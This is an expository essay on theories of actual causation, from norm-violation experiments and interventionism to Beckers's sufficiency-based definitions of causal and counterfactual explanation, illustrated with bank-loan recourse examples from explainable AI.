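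They claim that the criteria people already use for calling something a cause tend to pick out good targets for intervention, and that this makes the concept worth having. They do not offer this as a definition, because people who call something a cause need not be thinking about the best place to intervene, and nobody could ever manipulate some of the causes in astrophysics. They also do not claim that the concept evolved for this purpose.

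On this view, the concept has to be selective. John Stuart Mill thought the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that nobody had any philosophical right to single one out. Lewis and Hall also set selection aside. Hitchcock and Knobe agree that a causal model should treat all contributing factors alike, but they argue that if the concept of actual causation did too, people might as well talk only about patterns of counterfactual dependence.

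### Experiments on norms

To find out how people select causes, Hitchcock and Knobe drew on experiments in which two factors contribute to an outcome but only one violates a norm. In the best-known story, from a 2008 study by Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Each participant rated their agreement with one of two statements, that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did. Participants tended to agree with the statement about the professor and disagree with the one about the assistant.

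This might only show that people confuse causing a problem with being to blame for it. Hitchcock and Knobe therefore tested stories in which someone or something violates a norm but nobody is to blame for the outcome. In one, a patient can receive a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The pharmacist signs properly, the doctor signs against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. In another, a machine short-circuits when a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. The study had 3,422 participants. In a smaller experiment by Knobe, with 35 people per version, a factory machine breaks down for lack of oil. Oiling it is Lauren's job, not Jane's, and neither does it.

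| Story | Scale | Factor that violates the norm | Factor that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | 1 to 7 | Professor: 5.2 | Assistant: 2.8 |
| Drug | 1 to 7 | Doctor: 3.9 | Pharmacist: 2.5 |
| Short circuit | 1 to 7 | Red wire: 4.9 | Black wire: 2.7 |
| Unoiled machine | 0 to 6 | Lauren: 3.34 | Jane: 0.37 |

The differences are large, and blame cannot explain the results for the drug or the wires. But the doctor's rating is just below the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not on average agree that the doctor's decision caused the recovery. They only rejected this claim less firmly than the one about the pharmacist. The 327 participants who taught philosophy or had a doctorate in it showed the same pattern. For this group, the paper reports the same two averages, 5.3 and 3.5, for both the drug and wire stories, but very different test statistics, so one pair of averages is probably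 a misprint.

Hitchcock and Knobe explain the pattern by which counterfactuals people consider. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones who died in a car crash on his way home. Some read that he had left work early, and others that he had taken an unusual route. When they completed a sentence beginning "if only", each group tended to undo the unusual feature it had read about. In the same way, people readily imagine the professor leaving the pen alone, see that there would then have been no problem, and call his action a cause. They may never consider what would have happened if the assistant had not taken a pen.

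This habit is useful for several reasons. Suppose a reviewer rejects a paper because it uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could have avoided rejection by removing the word or getting a different reviewer, but only getting a different reviewer is likely to help with the next paper. Stopping the professor from taking pens corrects something he should not be doing, without inconveniencing the assistant, who has done nothing wrong. In the factory, asking Jane to oil the machine could take her away from her own job, and she and Lauren would each have to keep checking what the other had done. The same reasoning applies to good outcomes. A hospital that wanted more patients to get the drug should encourage doctors to sign, since the pharmacists already do.

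These are good reasons for preferring one target to another, but in all four stories both candidates pass the but-for test. The experiments therefore show how people choose among but-for causes. They don't show why people count Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, as a cause. Fischer (2023), in *Actual Causation and the Challenge of Purpose*, objects that Suzy is no better a target than Billy for someone who wants to save the bottle.

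Later experiments also complicate the idea that people prefer abnormal causes. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard's *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites several studies in which people favoured the abnormal factor when the outcome required both factors, but the normal one when either was enough. Other studies found that listeners can use these preferences to draw inferences from the cause a speaker mentions. Listeners who know which factor is normal can infer whether the outcome required both, and those who know whether it required both can infer which factor is normal.

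### Do norms belong in causation itself?

Some philosophers have taken such experiments to support definitions that include norms, such as those with a normality ordering. McDonald, in *Norms in Actual Causation*, thinks this inference is hasty, even if the ordinary concept of a cause involves norms. A familiar worry is that causation would depend on human interests if its definition included norms. McDonald points out that it could also vary with the choice of norm, since the same event can be statistically normal and morally abnormal.

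One argument for including norms is that a definition should fit people's judgments. McDonald replies that it should also fit the common belief that causation would be much the same if humans had never evolved. McDonald's causal relativism, on which causation holds relative to a set of background possibilities, can fit both. The professor's action is a cause relative to possibilities in which he leaves his pen and the assistant still takes one, and the assistant's action is a cause relative to possibilities in which she leaves hers and the professor still takes one. Both relations exist whatever the department's rules are. The rules only affect which possibilities people have in mind, and so which relation they report.

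This reply is convincing because the experiments measure what people say and cannot show whether norms determine the causal facts or only direct people's attention to some of them.

The other argument rests on Hitchcock and Knobe's claim that a concept of actual causation without norms would be useless. McDonald objects that people might have a concept for reasons other than its usefulness. Children first learn about causes partly from cues present in a single event. In the psychologist Albert Michotte's experiments, one object moves up to another and stops, and the second immediately moves off in the same direction. Viewers see the first object launch the second, unless the gap between the objects or the delay before the second moves is too large. People can notice this contact without comparing the event with others of its type, as they would have to do to apply a norm. McDonald therefore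 proposes that children begin with a norm-free concept of one thing causing another, and that the adult concept still refers to the same relation even if norms later affect how people identify it.

McDonald allows that norms might affect which cues young children notice, so the proposal needs further evidence. Hitchcock and Knobe also asked whether the concept is worth having, and the proposal answers this only in part, because an account of how children acquire the concept does not explain what adults gain by using it.

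### Causal thinking as a tool

The philosopher James Woodward has given the most developed account of what causal thinking in general is for. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he defended an interventionist theory on which, roughly, X causes Y if suitable interventions on X change Y. On this theory, explanations answer what-if-things-had-been-different questions by letting someone work out how an outcome would have differed if an intervention had changed the conditions that led to it.

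This requirement excludes some facts that make an outcome unsurprising without explaining it. Woodward discusses Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Anyone who knows that he takes the pills, and what they do, would expect this. But he would not have become pregnant without the pills either, so they do not explain the outcome.

Woodward (2014), in *A Functional Account of Causation*, proposed to understand causal thinking through its goals rather than through metaphysics or intuitions about cases. He developed the approach in *Causation with a Human Face* (2021), where he compares causal reasoning to a tool. Fischer's (2023) review of the book, *James Woodward: Causation with a Human Face*, explains that the word "cause", like "screwdriver", classifies things by their function. On Woodward's view, a way of reasoning about causes is good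 if it helps people find relationships they can use to control what happens. He can therefore ask both whether people reason as Lewis's theory describes and why they should.

This goal helps explain why people value some causal relationships more than others. A relationship that holds under many background conditions is useful in more situations than one that holds under few. Woodward applies this idea to cases like the fighter pilot and the bomber, which philosophers call double prevention because one event stops another that would have prevented the outcome. Tania Lombrozo found in 2010 that people more readily call such an event a cause when someone intends the arrangement than when it comes about by accident. Woodward argues that this is because intended arrangements usually depend less on circumstances.

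A similar point applies to how specifically one describes a cause. If a pigeon pecks at targets of any shade of red, "it pecked because the target was red" is a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was scarlet". Someone given only the second explanation might wrongly expect the pigeon to ignore a crimson target.

The approach also gives a smaller role to intuitions about examples. In *Introduction to Causation With A Human Face*, on The Brains Blog, Woodward argues that a philosopher who calls Suzy's rock the cause is reporting a judgment and predicting that other people will share it. Such predictions are often right, but experiments can test them. Woodward wants evidence from what people do as well as what they say. In one study, preschool children used the results of interventions on a toy with interlocking gears to work out how the gears were connected.

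Woodward is mainly concerned with general causal relationships, where his argument is strongest. Knowing that thrown rocks break bottles helps someone protect bottles, but it is less clear how knowing that Suzy's rock, and not Billy's, broke this one would help. Fischer suggests that causal thinking has many uses, including assigning responsibility.

### Handles for a plan

In the chapter *Actual Causation: What's the Use?* (2017), Hitchcock looked for a practical use specific to actual causes. If causes in general are handles people can use to change the world, he asked, what kind of handle is an actual cause? Yuya Shimizu (清水雄也) summarises the chapter in Japanese reading notes.

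Hitchcock's example is a version of the rock-throwing story in which Billy throws only if Suzy does not. Suppose Suzy is deciding whether to throw and cares only that the window breaks. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about, gives her no reason to prefer either choice, because her rock will break the window if she throws and Billy's will if she doesn't. She would be wrong to assume that Billy won't throw even if she doesn't. After she has thrown, however, people naturally take as given that Billy didn't throw, and then the breakage depends on Suzy's throw. Hitchcock thinks this explains why people usually make claims about actual causes in hindsight.

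The same calculation is useful beforehand to someone who can intervene more than once. Suppose Chris wants to protect the window. Stopping only Suzy would not save it, because Billy would throw. But if Chris also stops Billy, whether the window breaks depends on whether Suzy is stopped. Chris therefore needs to know what stopping Suzy would do given that Billy does not throw. The window would stay intact, which is written [ST←0, BT←0]WB=0, where WB stands for the window breaking. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition uses this same counterfactual to count Suzy's throw as a cause. More generally, someone planning backwards from a goal may decide on a later action and then ask what an earlier one would achieve combined with it. Hitchcock argues that claims of actual causation identify effects along particular routes, which people can use in plans of this kind.

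He illustrates the argument with a city council that is considering a law requiring helmets to reduce head injuries among cyclists. The council also wants more people to cycle and fewer accidents. The law could affect injuries by five routes.

| Route from the law to head injuries | Effect on injuries |
|---|---|
| More cyclists wear helmets, which protect them in a crash | Fewer |
| More cyclists wear helmets, which may cause accidents by obstructing sight or hearing or encouraging risks | More |
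| Some people give up cycling, so fewer people wear helmets that would protect them | More |
| Some people give up cycling, so there are fewer accidents caused by helmets | Fewer |
| Some people give up cycling, so there are fewer cycling accidents | Fewer |

The law's overall effect depends on the strength of all five routes and is hard to predict. The council can improve the result with other measures, such as subsidising helmets, paying for advertisements in which local celebrities wear them, or building cycle paths, so that fewer people give up cycling. To choose these measures, it needs to know what the law does by each route. Hitchcock warns that this knowledge helps only as part of a complete plan, since the law alone might increase head injuries.

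The example gives a good reason to learn about separate routes, but a weaker reason to make judgments about actual causes. The council is planning future measures, and with a full causal model it could calculate the effects of any combination of them without calling anything an actual cause. So Hitchcock and Knobe's original puzzle remains for anyone who already knows all the equations. Most people do not know them all, and often learn about causes from what others tell them.

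### Explaining to someone who lacks the model

Harding and colleagues start from a conversation in which one person asks why something happened and another answers. The listener does not know which of several causal models is correct, or what the context was. He also has a decision to make, and the speaker wants to help. Their theory adapts a standard approach in linguistics that models how people interpret each other's choice of words. Let w stand for a possible causal model together with its context, and m for a message such as "the house burned because its roof was thatched". The theory then has three parts:

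- A *literal listener* rules out every w in which m is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the others.
- A *speaker* chooses m with a probability proportional to exp(β[U(m, w) − Cost(m)]). U is the reward the literal listener could expect after hearing m, Cost is the effort of saying and understanding it, and β measures how reliably she chooses the best message.
- A *pragmatic listener* asks why she chose m, and gives each w a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability that she would have said m if w were true.

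An explanation is good if it increases the reward the pragmatic listener can expect from his decision. In one example, a house with a thatched roof has burned down during a drought. Bob, who also has a thatched roof, knows these facts but not whether the fire depended on the roof alone, the drought alone, both together or either one. He considers the four possibilities equally likely. Replacing his roof has a value of 0. Keeping it has a value of 1 if only drought matters and −1 otherwise.

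The fire in fact required both the roof and the drought, so either one would be a true explanation. But learning about the roof is more useful to Bob. If he chooses by the same exponential rule, with β = 1, his probability of replacing the roof is about 62% before he hears from Alice. If he takes her message literally, that probability rises to about 73% when she mentions the roof and falls to about 58% when she mentions the drought.

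Often the speaker doesn't know what decision the listener faces. In that case, Harding and colleagues assume the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in a range of similar situations. Suppose that 20% of houses have thatched roofs, that drought occurs 70% of the time, and that the two are independent. If a fire requires both, changing the roof affects the outcome whenever there is a drought (70% of the time), while changing the drought affects it 20% of the time. If either is enough, changing the roof matters only when there is no drought (30% of the time), while changing the drought matters 80% of the time. The speaker should therefore mention the unusual factor when both are necessary and the usual one when either is enough, which is the pattern in the later experiments.

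Halpern and Pearl's formal definition of explanation includes requirements that Harding and colleagues instead derive from conversation. One is that an explanation must include something the listener did not already know. But an explanation that mentions only a cause the listener knew about can still be useful. Suppose Charlie is cross with Bob, who knows that his lateness is one reason and wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. If Alice tells him "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday had nothing to do with it, since otherwise she would have mentioned it. He now knows what to apologise for.

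Halpern and Pearl also require that no part of an explanation be enough by itself. If two roommates each drank enough of Bob's milk to leave the carton noticeably emptier, this requirement rules out an explanation that names both. But Bob needs both names if he wants to confront everyone responsible. Speakers often prefer short explanations because they take less effort, but they have reason to give a longer one when the extra information is worth it.

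The milk and apology cases differ from the roof case because Bob's decisions depend on what particular people have already done. General knowledge of what empties milk cartons or annoys Charlie would not be enough for him to decide. In these two cases a claim about an actual cause is useful in its own right, while in the roof case it is useful mainly for what it implies about future fires.

However, the account does not explain what makes something an actual cause. It assumes that a "because" statement is literally true when it names an actual cause, and Harding and colleagues require only that the definition count both events as causes in cases of overdetermination. Beckers reverses this order, first defining which explanations guide action and then using them to define actual causes.

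## Which explanations tell an agent what to do?

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) asks what an explanation must include before someone can safely act on it. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that develops ways to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. People often want to act on these explanations, for instance by changing something before they apply again. But machine-learning models learn from observations, and a feature that reliably accompanies an outcome may not cause it. Beckers assumes that we know the full causal model and that it is deterministic, because he wants to define explanations that are safe to act on and leaves the problem of finding them to others.

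### A loan and a deposit box

Beckers adapts his main example from one that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) gave in *Algorithmic Recourse*, a paper about advising people on how to reverse an algorithm's decision. A bank decides on loans by looking at income and savings. Applicants save 30% of their income on top of an initial deposit, and those with very large savings rent a safety deposit box at the bank. The equations are:

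- Savings = 0.3 × Income + Deposit
- Box = 1 if Savings > 1,000,000, and 0 otherwise
- Loan = 1 if Income + 5 × Savings > 225,000, and 0 otherwise

The context sets Income and Deposit. Anyone with a box has over 1,000,000 in savings, and five times that amount is far above the bank's threshold. A machine-learning model trained on past applications could therefore learn that people with boxes get loans, and this rule would hold for every applicant it was tested on. Some XAI researchers would accept "has a deposit box" as a sufficient explanation of the approval.

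Advising an applicant to rent a box would not help her get the loan. Suppose she has an income of 20,000, made no initial deposit and has savings of 6,000, so her total is 20,000 + 5 × 6,000 = 50,000. If she rents a box, her total is still 50,000, which is too low, because savings affect who has a box and not the reverse. In the notation of causal models, Loan = 1 holds in every context where Box = 1, but [Box←1]Loan=1 does not hold in every context. Advising her to build up savings of 45,001 would help, because five times this sum is 225,005, which is enough even for someone with no income. So [Savings←45,001]Loan=1 does hold in every context.

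### Three kinds of sufficiency

Advice based on real causes can also mislead. Suppose another applicant has an income of 50,000 and made an initial deposit of 25,000. Her savings are 15,000 + 25,000 = 40,000, and her total is 250,000, which is enough for a loan. Someone tells her that her income and initial deposit suffice. She concludes that she doesn't need such large savings, so she spends 20,000 of them before applying. Her total falls to 150,000, and the bank refuses her.

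She would have good reason to be upset, but what she heard was true in one sense. Her income and deposit did guarantee the loan, as long as nobody interfered with her savings. Beckers makes the different senses precise with three definitions from his earlier paper *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021). As before, X = x can stand for the values of several variables.

- X = x is *weakly sufficient* for Y = y if [X←x]Y=y holds in every context. Here nobody intervenes on any other variable.
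- X = x is *directly sufficient* for Y = y if [X←x, C←c]Y=y holds in every context and for all values c, where C contains every variable other than X and Y. Here interventions on the other variables make no difference.
- X = x is *strongly sufficient* for Y = y along a network N if N includes Y, and X = x is directly sufficient for N = n, for some values n that include y.

Strong sufficiency divides the remaining variables into those in the network, which everyone must leave alone, and those outside it, which may take any values at all. Under these conditions, X = x must determine the value of every variable in the network, including the outcome. The applicant's income and deposit are strongly sufficient for the loan along a network that contains her savings. If nobody intervenes on her savings, they will be 40,000 and the bank will approve the loan, whether or not she has a deposit box.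 (The network formally includes the loan too, but it is simpler to name only the other variables.)

| What the applicant has | Always accompanies approval | Weakly sufficient | Strongly sufficient | Directly sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A deposit box | Yes | No | No | No |
| Income of 50,000 and deposit of 25,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, along savings | No |
| Savings of 45,001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

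Direct sufficiency is the safest of the three, but it leaves out too much. When Suzy throws at the bottle alone, her throw is directly sufficient for her rock's hitting, and the hit is directly sufficient for the bottle's shattering. But the throw is not directly sufficient for the shattering, because someone could swat the rock out of the air. Beckers proved in 2021 that, once we remove redundant conditions, a directly sufficient set contains only variables that appear in the outcome's own equation. Such an explanation may give people nothing they can act on. Karimi and colleagues mention credit scores, which people can change only by changing other things, such as their salary or savings. If a bank looked only at the score, a direct explanation would include the score but not how to improve it. Strong sufficiency allows an explanation in terms of salary, with the score in the network.

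Every directly sufficient condition is strongly sufficient along some network, and every strongly sufficient condition is weakly sufficient, but neither implication works in reverse. The income and deposit example shows that a strongly sufficient condition need not be directly sufficient. The railway switch example shows that a weakly sufficient condition need not be strongly sufficient. The train arrives by one track or the other in every context, so even the colour of the driver's hat is weakly sufficient for its arrival. It is not strongly sufficient, because the hat does not determine which track the train takes, so no network can connect the two. Beckers requires a network because he thinks of it as carrying the influence of X to Y.

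### Good sufficient explanations

Woodward requires an explanation to answer what-if questions, and Beckers adds that it must also name the variables that nobody may manipulate. He defines a *sufficient explanation* of Y = y as a pair (X = x, N), where X = x is strongly sufficient for Y = y along N. The explanation is *actual* if X really has the value x.

This definition allows an explanation to include unnecessary details, such as the applicant having no deposit box. Beckers therefore says that one explanation *dominates* another explanation of the same outcome if every variable in the first explanation's conditions also appears in the second's conditions, and every variable in the first's network also appears in the second's network. The domination is strict if the second does not also dominate the first. An actual sufficient explanation is *good* if no other actual sufficient explanation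 strictly dominates it.

An outcome can have several good explanations. The applicant's loan, before she spends anything, has at least these two:

1. Her income is 50,000 and her initial deposit was 25,000, with savings in the network.
2. Her income is 50,000 and her savings are 40,000, with no network apart from the loan itself.

Neither explanation dominates the other, since the first does not use savings as a condition and the second does not include the deposit. The first is useful to someone deciding how much to deposit who will then let the savings grow as usual. The second would have been better for the applicant who wanted to spend some of her savings, because it includes the amount she was about to reduce.

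The network protects her from a costly mistake, but it restricts her more than necessary. The first explanation requires her to keep her savings unchanged, although she could have spent just under 5,000 and still got the loan, and adding to her savings would have done no harm. To find out how much she can spend, she needs a sufficient explanation with values that are not actual, such as an income of 50,000 and savings of 35,001.

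### Changing an outcome

Sufficient explanations describe what guarantees an outcome. Someone whose application has failed wants to know what change would lead to a different outcome. Beckers defines counterfactual explanations for this purpose and illustrates them with an applicant who has an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. Of those savings, 22,500 is 30% of his income, so his initial deposit must have been 2,500. His total is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, so the bank refuses him.

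He is 25,000 short of the total he needs. If we hold his savings fixed at 25,000, each extra dollar of income adds one dollar to his total, so his income must rise to just over 100,000. But he saves 30% of what he earns, and the bank multiplies savings by five. If his savings rise with his income as usual, each extra dollar of income adds 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the total. He then needs an income of just over 85,000, which would bring his savings to just over 28,000.

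The first calculation follows the usual approach in XAI, which Sandra Wachter and colleagues introduced in 2017. That approach looks for an imaginary applicant who gets the loan and differs from the real one in only a few features. The second calculation is the but-for test. Beckers treats both as special cases of the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. The witness contains every variable except income and the loan in the first case and is empty in the second.

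The lower figure, however, leaves room for the same misunderstanding as before. If the applicant hears only that an income of just over 85,000 would be enough, he may raise his income and spend some of his savings, and the bank will refuse him again. Beckers therefore includes a network here too. X = x rather than X = x′ is a *counterfactual explanation* of Y = y, relative to some actual values W = w and a network N, if

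- X = x and W = w together are an actual sufficient explanation of Y = y along N, and
- X = x′ and W = w together are a sufficient explanation of some other outcome, Y = y′, along the same N.

For the refused applicant, X is his income, W is his initial deposit of 2,500, and N contains his savings. Under these conditions, an income of 75,000 guarantees refusal and an income of just over 85,000 guarantees approval. The higher income also gives a counterfactual explanation, but that explanation has his savings of 25,000 in W and only the loan in N.

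Putting savings in W means holding them fixed at 25,000, an intervention the applicant could carry out by spending any extra money he would otherwise have saved. Leaving savings in the network N means letting them rise with his income. The target for his income differs between the two cases, so an explanation that gave the target without specifying how to treat savings would be incomplete.

A counterfactual explanation is good if no other strictly dominates it, where domination now compares the variables in X, W and N separately. Beckers connects these explanations to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition by proving that Y = y depends on X = x rather than X = x′ under some witness if and only if X = x rather than X = x′ is a good counterfactual explanation of Y = y relative to some W = w and N.

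The proof from left to right starts with any witness and adds the actual values of all other variables that the context sets directly, such as the initial deposit. Together with X, these values determine everything else in the model, so the remaining variables can serve as the network. Changing X to x′ does not change the added values, so the outcome changes as it did before. Removing everything redundant from W and N then gives a good explanation. In the other direction, strong sufficiency implies weak sufficiency, so setting X to x′ and W to w produces the other outcome, and W can serve as the witness.

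This argument works for single events but needs an extra condition for combinations. Beckers's proof leaves aside the requirement that no smaller part of X would do, then adds it to both sides, but domination alone does not impose it. In the late preemption story, the two throws together, rather than no throws, are a counterfactual explanation of the shattering with W empty and both hits in the network. No other explanation strictly dominates this one, because an explanation by Suzy's throw alone has to put Billy's miss in W. Yet the modified definition does not count the pair as a cause, since Suzy's throw is a cause by itself. The theorem therefore holds for combinations only if "good" also excludes any X with a smaller part that provides its own counterfactual explanation.

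With that correction, the theorem implies that the modified definition's causes are the events that someone could have changed to get a different outcome, if they could also keep W at its actual values and leave N alone. How useful this is to an agent depends on how hard it is to keep W fixed. The refused applicant's initial deposit is in the past, so it will stay at 2,500 without any effort. In Hitchcock's window example, Chris has to stop Billy to keep W fixed.

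Counterfactual explanations also concern what would have happened in the original situation, while the applicant wants to know what will happen when he applies again. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates the gap with a student who fails an exam and is advised to attend office hours before resitting it. Her ability will probably be much the same at the resit, but she may be more tired or stressed, so she could fail even if office hours would have got her through the first exam. The paper therefore models the conditions before and after the action as related but not identical. Beckers avoids this problem by assuming a fully known model without chance, but real applicants still face it.

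### What happens when inputs do not affect each other

Full causal models are hard to obtain, so many methods for explaining decisions do without them and treat the inputs as causally independent. In the loan example, this would mean ignoring the effect of income on savings. Beckers calls this assumption Independence and defines it as no input appearing in the equation for another. He proves three theorems about how it affects his definitions.

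The first is that weak, strong and direct sufficiency for an outcome become equivalent. Suppose X = x is weakly sufficient for Y = y, and choose any values for the other inputs. Some context gives them those values, and setting X to x does not change them, because X has no influence on them. Weak sufficiency guarantees Y = y in this context, and therefore with the chosen values. The choice was arbitrary, so X = x is directly sufficient. Direct sufficiency implies strong sufficiency, which implies weak sufficiency, so all three are equivalent.

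The second theorem gives the same result for counterfactual dependence. If changing X doesn't change any of the other inputs, holding some or all of them fixed makes no difference, so every choice of witness gives the same answer. The two figures of 100,000 and 85,000 would then have been equal.

Beckers defines an actual cause, roughly, as a part of a good sufficient explanation that at least one alternative value could not replace. Under Independence, by the third theorem, every part of a good sufficient explanation is an actual cause. Each part is then also a direct cause, meaning that it belongs to a good explanation whose network contains only the outcome.

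Sufficiency does not imply counterfactual dependence. If two gunmen act independently and each shot is sufficient for the victim's death, the death does not depend on either shot alone.

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, find a similar effect in Halpern's own definition of a sufficient cause. That definition requires the cause to guarantee the outcome in every context, and some part of the cause to belong to an actual cause. They prove that the second requirement is redundant if the inputs are independent and a few other conditions hold. Without independence, it can exclude a candidate that meets the first. Their example has the same form as the story of the gang leader and the henchman, where the second requirement excludes the henchman's shot.

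These results mean that a method based on Independence cannot represent the distinction the applicants needed between "leave your savings alone" and "keep your savings at 25,000", because both are the same in its model. Karimi and colleagues had already shown that advice from such a method is certain to work in general only if the features a person changes do not affect other features. Otherwise the person must also hold those other features fixed, which may be difficult or impossible.

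The recommended change can be too large or too small as a result. In the loan example, ignoring the effect of income on savings makes the applicant aim for a raise of just over 25,000 when just over 10,000 would be enough. Plečko and colleagues give an example where the recommended change is too small. A lender requires income to exceed spending by at least 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. If spending stayed the same, 0.5 more income would be enough. But if people spend half of any extra income, the applicant needs 1 more, and if they spend all of it, no raise is enough.

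Karimi and colleagues also tried to measure how much extra effort the assumption leads to, using a German data set on credit risk. They fitted a simple causal model in which gender and age influence the amount of credit, which influences the repayment period. For one 32-year-old man whom the predictor rated as risky, the usual method's advice amounted to waiting six years. Under the causal model, he needed only to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which they calculated as 42% less effort. Across 50 people with unfavourable ratings, the usual advice required on average 39% more effort than the best causal advice for one type of predictor and 65% more for another. These figures depend on how one compares a year's wait with a smaller loan, and on a causal model that the researchers fitted with linear regression and did not test by intervention.

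Methods that assume Independence can still be useful for other purposes. Beckers accepts them for explaining how a machine-learning model behaves, rather than what people should do. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes counterfactual explanations without a causal model as useful mainly for auditing and debugging.

The independence assumption may even be true for images. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) note in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that covering some pixels does not change the others, even though neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Covering a cat's ear in a photograph, for example, does not change its eye. But *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) acknowledges that independence fails for tabular data, the usual form of loan applications.

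## How does the explanation-based definition pick out actual causes?

According to Beckers, an actual cause is part of a good sufficient explanation, and replacing it with some alternative would have made that explanation worse. This definition falls between counterfactual and sufficient explanation. A counterfactual explanation shows an agent what would have led to a different outcome, but often no short one exists. When two gunmen shoot the same victim, for example, changing one shot alone would not have saved him. Sufficient explanations are easier to find, but they only describe what guarantees an outcome and don't compare an action with its alternatives.

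### When one value can replace another

In a sufficient explanation, the conditions guarantee the outcome as long as nobody intervenes on the network. To test a candidate cause, we split these conditions into the candidate, X = x, and the rest, W = w. Beckers then needs two definitions:

- If X = x and W = w are together a sufficient explanation of Y = y along N, the value x′ *can replace* x when X = x′ and W = w are together a sufficient explanation of the same outcome along N or some part of N.
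- X = x rather than X = x′ is an *actual cause* of Y = y if X = x is part of a good sufficient explanation of Y = y in which x′ cannot replace x.

To replace x, therefore, the alternative must lead to the same outcome under the same other conditions, without protecting any further variables. The variables in the network may take different values along the way. Beckers proves that there is no need to check separately whether x′ would suffice with only some of the conditions in W. If x′ and part of W guarantee the outcome whatever values the other variables take, they also guarantee it when the rest of W keeps its actual values.

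### Fire and sprinklers

Beckers illustrates the definition with a short circuit that starts a fire in an office building. The flames set off the sprinklers, the sprinklers put out the flames, and the building does not burn down. Let F stand for the fire, SP for the sprinklers going off and BD for the building burning down. The equations are SP = F and BD = F and not SP, and the actual values are F = 1, SP = 1 and BD = 0. The fire turns out not to be a cause of the building's survival:

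1. The fire is strongly sufficient for BD = 0 along a network that contains the sprinklers, because it sets them off and they save the building.
2. This explanation is good. Without the fire as a condition, nothing determines whether the sprinklers go off. Without the sprinklers in the network, somebody could disable them and the building would burn.
3. If F is 0 instead, the building survives whatever the sprinklers do, so the network needs only the outcome itself.
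4. The second network is part of the first, so F = 0 can replace F = 1.

The sprinklers are a cause. Their going off guarantees that the building survives, and their staying off does not.

The example also shows why Beckers doesn't treat every part of a good sufficient explanation as a cause. Someone who treated them all as causes might conclude that starting fires is a way to keep buildings standing. Having no fire keeps a building standing more reliably, because sprinklers can fail or be sabotaged.

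The equations also fit the examples that were problems for Lewis's theory. If Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy blocks it, her throw corresponds to the fire and his block to the sprinklers, so her throw is not a cause of the window staying intact. Similarly, the falling boulder is not a cause of the hiker's survival.

However, this result depends on the choice of variables. Suppose we add a variable H for whether flames are spreading, with H = F and BD = H and not SP. The explanation by the fire still needs only the sprinklers in its network, because they save the building whatever the value of H. The explanation by the absence of fire now needs H in its network, because an intervention could set flames spreading in some other way. Neither network is part of the other, so F = 0 can no longer replace F = 1, and the fire becomes a cause of the building's survival. Hitchcock's advice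 about the boulder would also justify leaving out H, since hardly anyone takes seriously the possibility of flames spreading without a fire. But then the definition can be used to advise against arson only if the modeller has left out H.

### The rich applicant

Beckers also describes a richer applicant to the same bank, which approves anyone whose income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. She has an income of 250,000 and made an initial deposit of 50,000, so her savings are 75,000 + 50,000 = 125,000 and her total is 875,000. Her approval does not depend on her income, because with no income she would still have her 50,000 deposit, and five times that is 250,000.

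Her income is nevertheless an actual cause of the approval. It exceeds the threshold by itself, so it guarantees the loan whatever happens to her savings. An income of 200,000 would not, because she might spend her savings before applying. Her income being 250,000 rather than 200,000 is therefore a cause, but its being 250,000 rather than 230,000 is not, since 230,000 would also be enough by itself. Beckers calls a value an *optimal* cause if no alternative could replace it, and her income does not meet this stricter standard.

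The definition gives a less sensible result for her deposit. A deposit of 50,000 secures the loan at any income, as long as nobody touches the savings. But strong sufficiency requires the conditions to determine the exact value of every variable in the network, and her savings vary with her income, so the deposit alone is not a sufficient explanation. If we add her income to fix the savings, the deposit becomes redundant, because her income is enough without it. The deposit is therefore not a cause of the approval, although the savings it went into are. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts the income and the deposit together as a cause, because she would have been refused if she had had neither. A weaker requirement, that the network's values stay within a range that secures the outcome, would let the deposit count as a cause.

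### What counterfactual explanations contain

Beckers proves that every counterfactual explanation contains an actual cause. Suppose that X = x rather than X = x′ is a counterfactual explanation of Y = y relative to W = w and N. Then X, or some part of it, is an actual cause of Y = y when we compare its actual value with its value in x′. The proof has four steps:

1. By definition, X = x and W = w guarantee Y = y, while X = x′ and W = w guarantee some other outcome.
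2. Remove redundant conditions and network variables from the explanation of Y = y until it is good.
3. Some part of X must remain. If the remaining conditions all came from W, they would guarantee Y = y even when X = x′, which contradicts step 1.
4. The alternative value of that part cannot replace its actual value. If it could, setting X to x′ and W to w would again produce Y = y, with the same contradiction.

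If X is a single event, the part that remains must be X itself. Therefore, any single event that is a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition or passes the but-for test is also an actual cause under the explanation-based definition. The reverse does not hold, as the rich applicant's income shows.

In 2021, Beckers combined six notions of sufficiency with two notions of necessity to produce twelve definitions of actual causation. One is equivalent to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, and another is the explanation-based definition, apart from a minor difference in how it excludes redundant conditions. Both definitions require that the cause and some other actual facts be sufficient for the outcome, and that an alternative to the cause not be sufficient.

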